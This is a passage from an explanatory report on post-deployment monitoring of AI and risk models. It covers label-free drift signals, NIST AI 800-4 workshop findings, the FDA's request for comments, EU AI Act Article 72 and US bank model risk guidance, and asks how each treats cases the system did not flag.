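Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that need no labels. Falling slopes were associated with missing inputs, such as recent vital signs, and with late data. Such measures explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, while changes in the patient population explained 5% to 7%. These associations don't prove that the missing data caused the drift.

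Kopanitsa recommends that hospitals act on such signals as early warnings, before the outcomes are known, and use the labels later to confirm the problem. This would cover every prediction, whether or not it triggered an alert, and it seems sensible for failures in the flow of data. It would not detect a new kind of case whose inputs are complete, on time and ordinary.

### What practitioners told NIST

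Studies like these come from organisations with good records and researchers to analyse them. NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, gives a broader picture of the obstacles. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, the first with 33 people from federal agencies, the second with 26 outside experts and the third with 157 members of an AI consortium. That makes 216 people, although the report gives the total as over 250. They also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and the literature by theme. The workshop quotations come from notes, not recordings.

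The result is a list of what practitioners find difficult. It doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems or what share of their predictions they label. It focuses on generative AI, though the authors think the concepts are relevant to other kinds of model.

- **Ground truth.** NIST AI 800-4 lists the lack of high-quality labelled data as a barrier. It cites research that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" and calls for methods that need fewer of them.
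- **Drift.** Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They also wanted a baseline from before deployment and limits that would trigger a review when performance moves too far from it.
- **Cost.** Several participants mentioned the cost of comprehensive monitoring, and some pointed out that having people review cases raises it further. Participants also said that organisations may choose to avoid monitoring because of the expense. The report gives no prices, so it can't help an operator decide how many audits to buy.

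Participants also named the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. Checking only the predictions that trigger action is a clear case of this. But NIST AI 800-4 treats missing labels as a general shortage and doesn't discuss operators who have thousands of labels above the action threshold and none below it. It also sets no requirements, so it doesn't oblige anyone to collect evidence about cases the system did not act on.

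### What the FDA asked

On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked how manufacturers and hospitals monitor AI in use (Newberger, 2025). In *Request for Comments*, Newberger sees the agency's main concern as whether devices remain safe and effective over their whole life. The public had until 1 December 2025 to reply.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) contains six groups of questions. They cover these subjects:

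- the measures people use for safety and performance, and over what period
- the tools they use, and how they divide the work between experts and automated checks
- where their data come from, and how they deal with gaps in them
- what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance declines
- how the behaviour of users affects performance over time
- the practical obstacles, incentives and privacy protections involved

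The agency was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use.

None of the FDA's questions is about how to find patients the device failed to flag. The closest is the one about incomplete data, which a hospital could answer by explaining that it has no outcomes for these patients. But a hospital that reviews only flagged scans could answer every question without mentioning the unflagged ones. The request also creates no duties, since the FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

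### The EU's monitoring duty

*Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse relevant performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The data must let providers evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

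The article doesn't mention cases the system did not act on. It arguably covers them indirectly, because those requirements include accuracy. A provider that has promised its software finds 90% of tuberculosis cases can't check this without some information about the people the software did not flag. If it has promised only that 40% of alerts will be correct, labels from the alerts are enough. How much of the score range a provider has to monitor may therefore depend on the accuracy measure.

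Providers also depend on others for their data. A company that sells a risk model to hospitals doesn't usually see what happens to the patients. Article 72 allows the data to come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, so a provider could easily end up with whatever labels its customers already have. In many cases those would be labels for the predictions the customers acted on.

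The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The monitoring duty may already apply to some of those products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. If that reading is right, providers of these products must already monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply to them, and it is unclear what their monitoring must show in the meantime.

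The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template could close much of the gap by including a table of the number of predictions and labels in each score range. A row with no labels would show that the provider has no evidence for that range. The provider could then collect labels by randomly auditing predictions in that range at a known rate.

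### US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced a 2011 framework for US banks' models with new guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan a separate request for information on AI models, including those two kinds.

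The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes two practices. *Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If the two persistently differ by more than the bank's limits allow, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. *Ongoing monitoring* evaluates whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Both practices also apply to models bought from vendors.

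Neither description mentions refused applicants or payments that passed without an alert. The form of outcomes analysis depends partly on "data availability", so a bank could argue that it only has the data to compare scores with outcomes for investigated payments. The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

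A careful bank could still use the guidance to justify audits. The regulators say that effective monitoring may include a regular review of a model's known limitations. The lack of labels below the threshold is one such limitation. Once the bank lists it, staff have to explain at each review why the bank still has no evidence about those payments.
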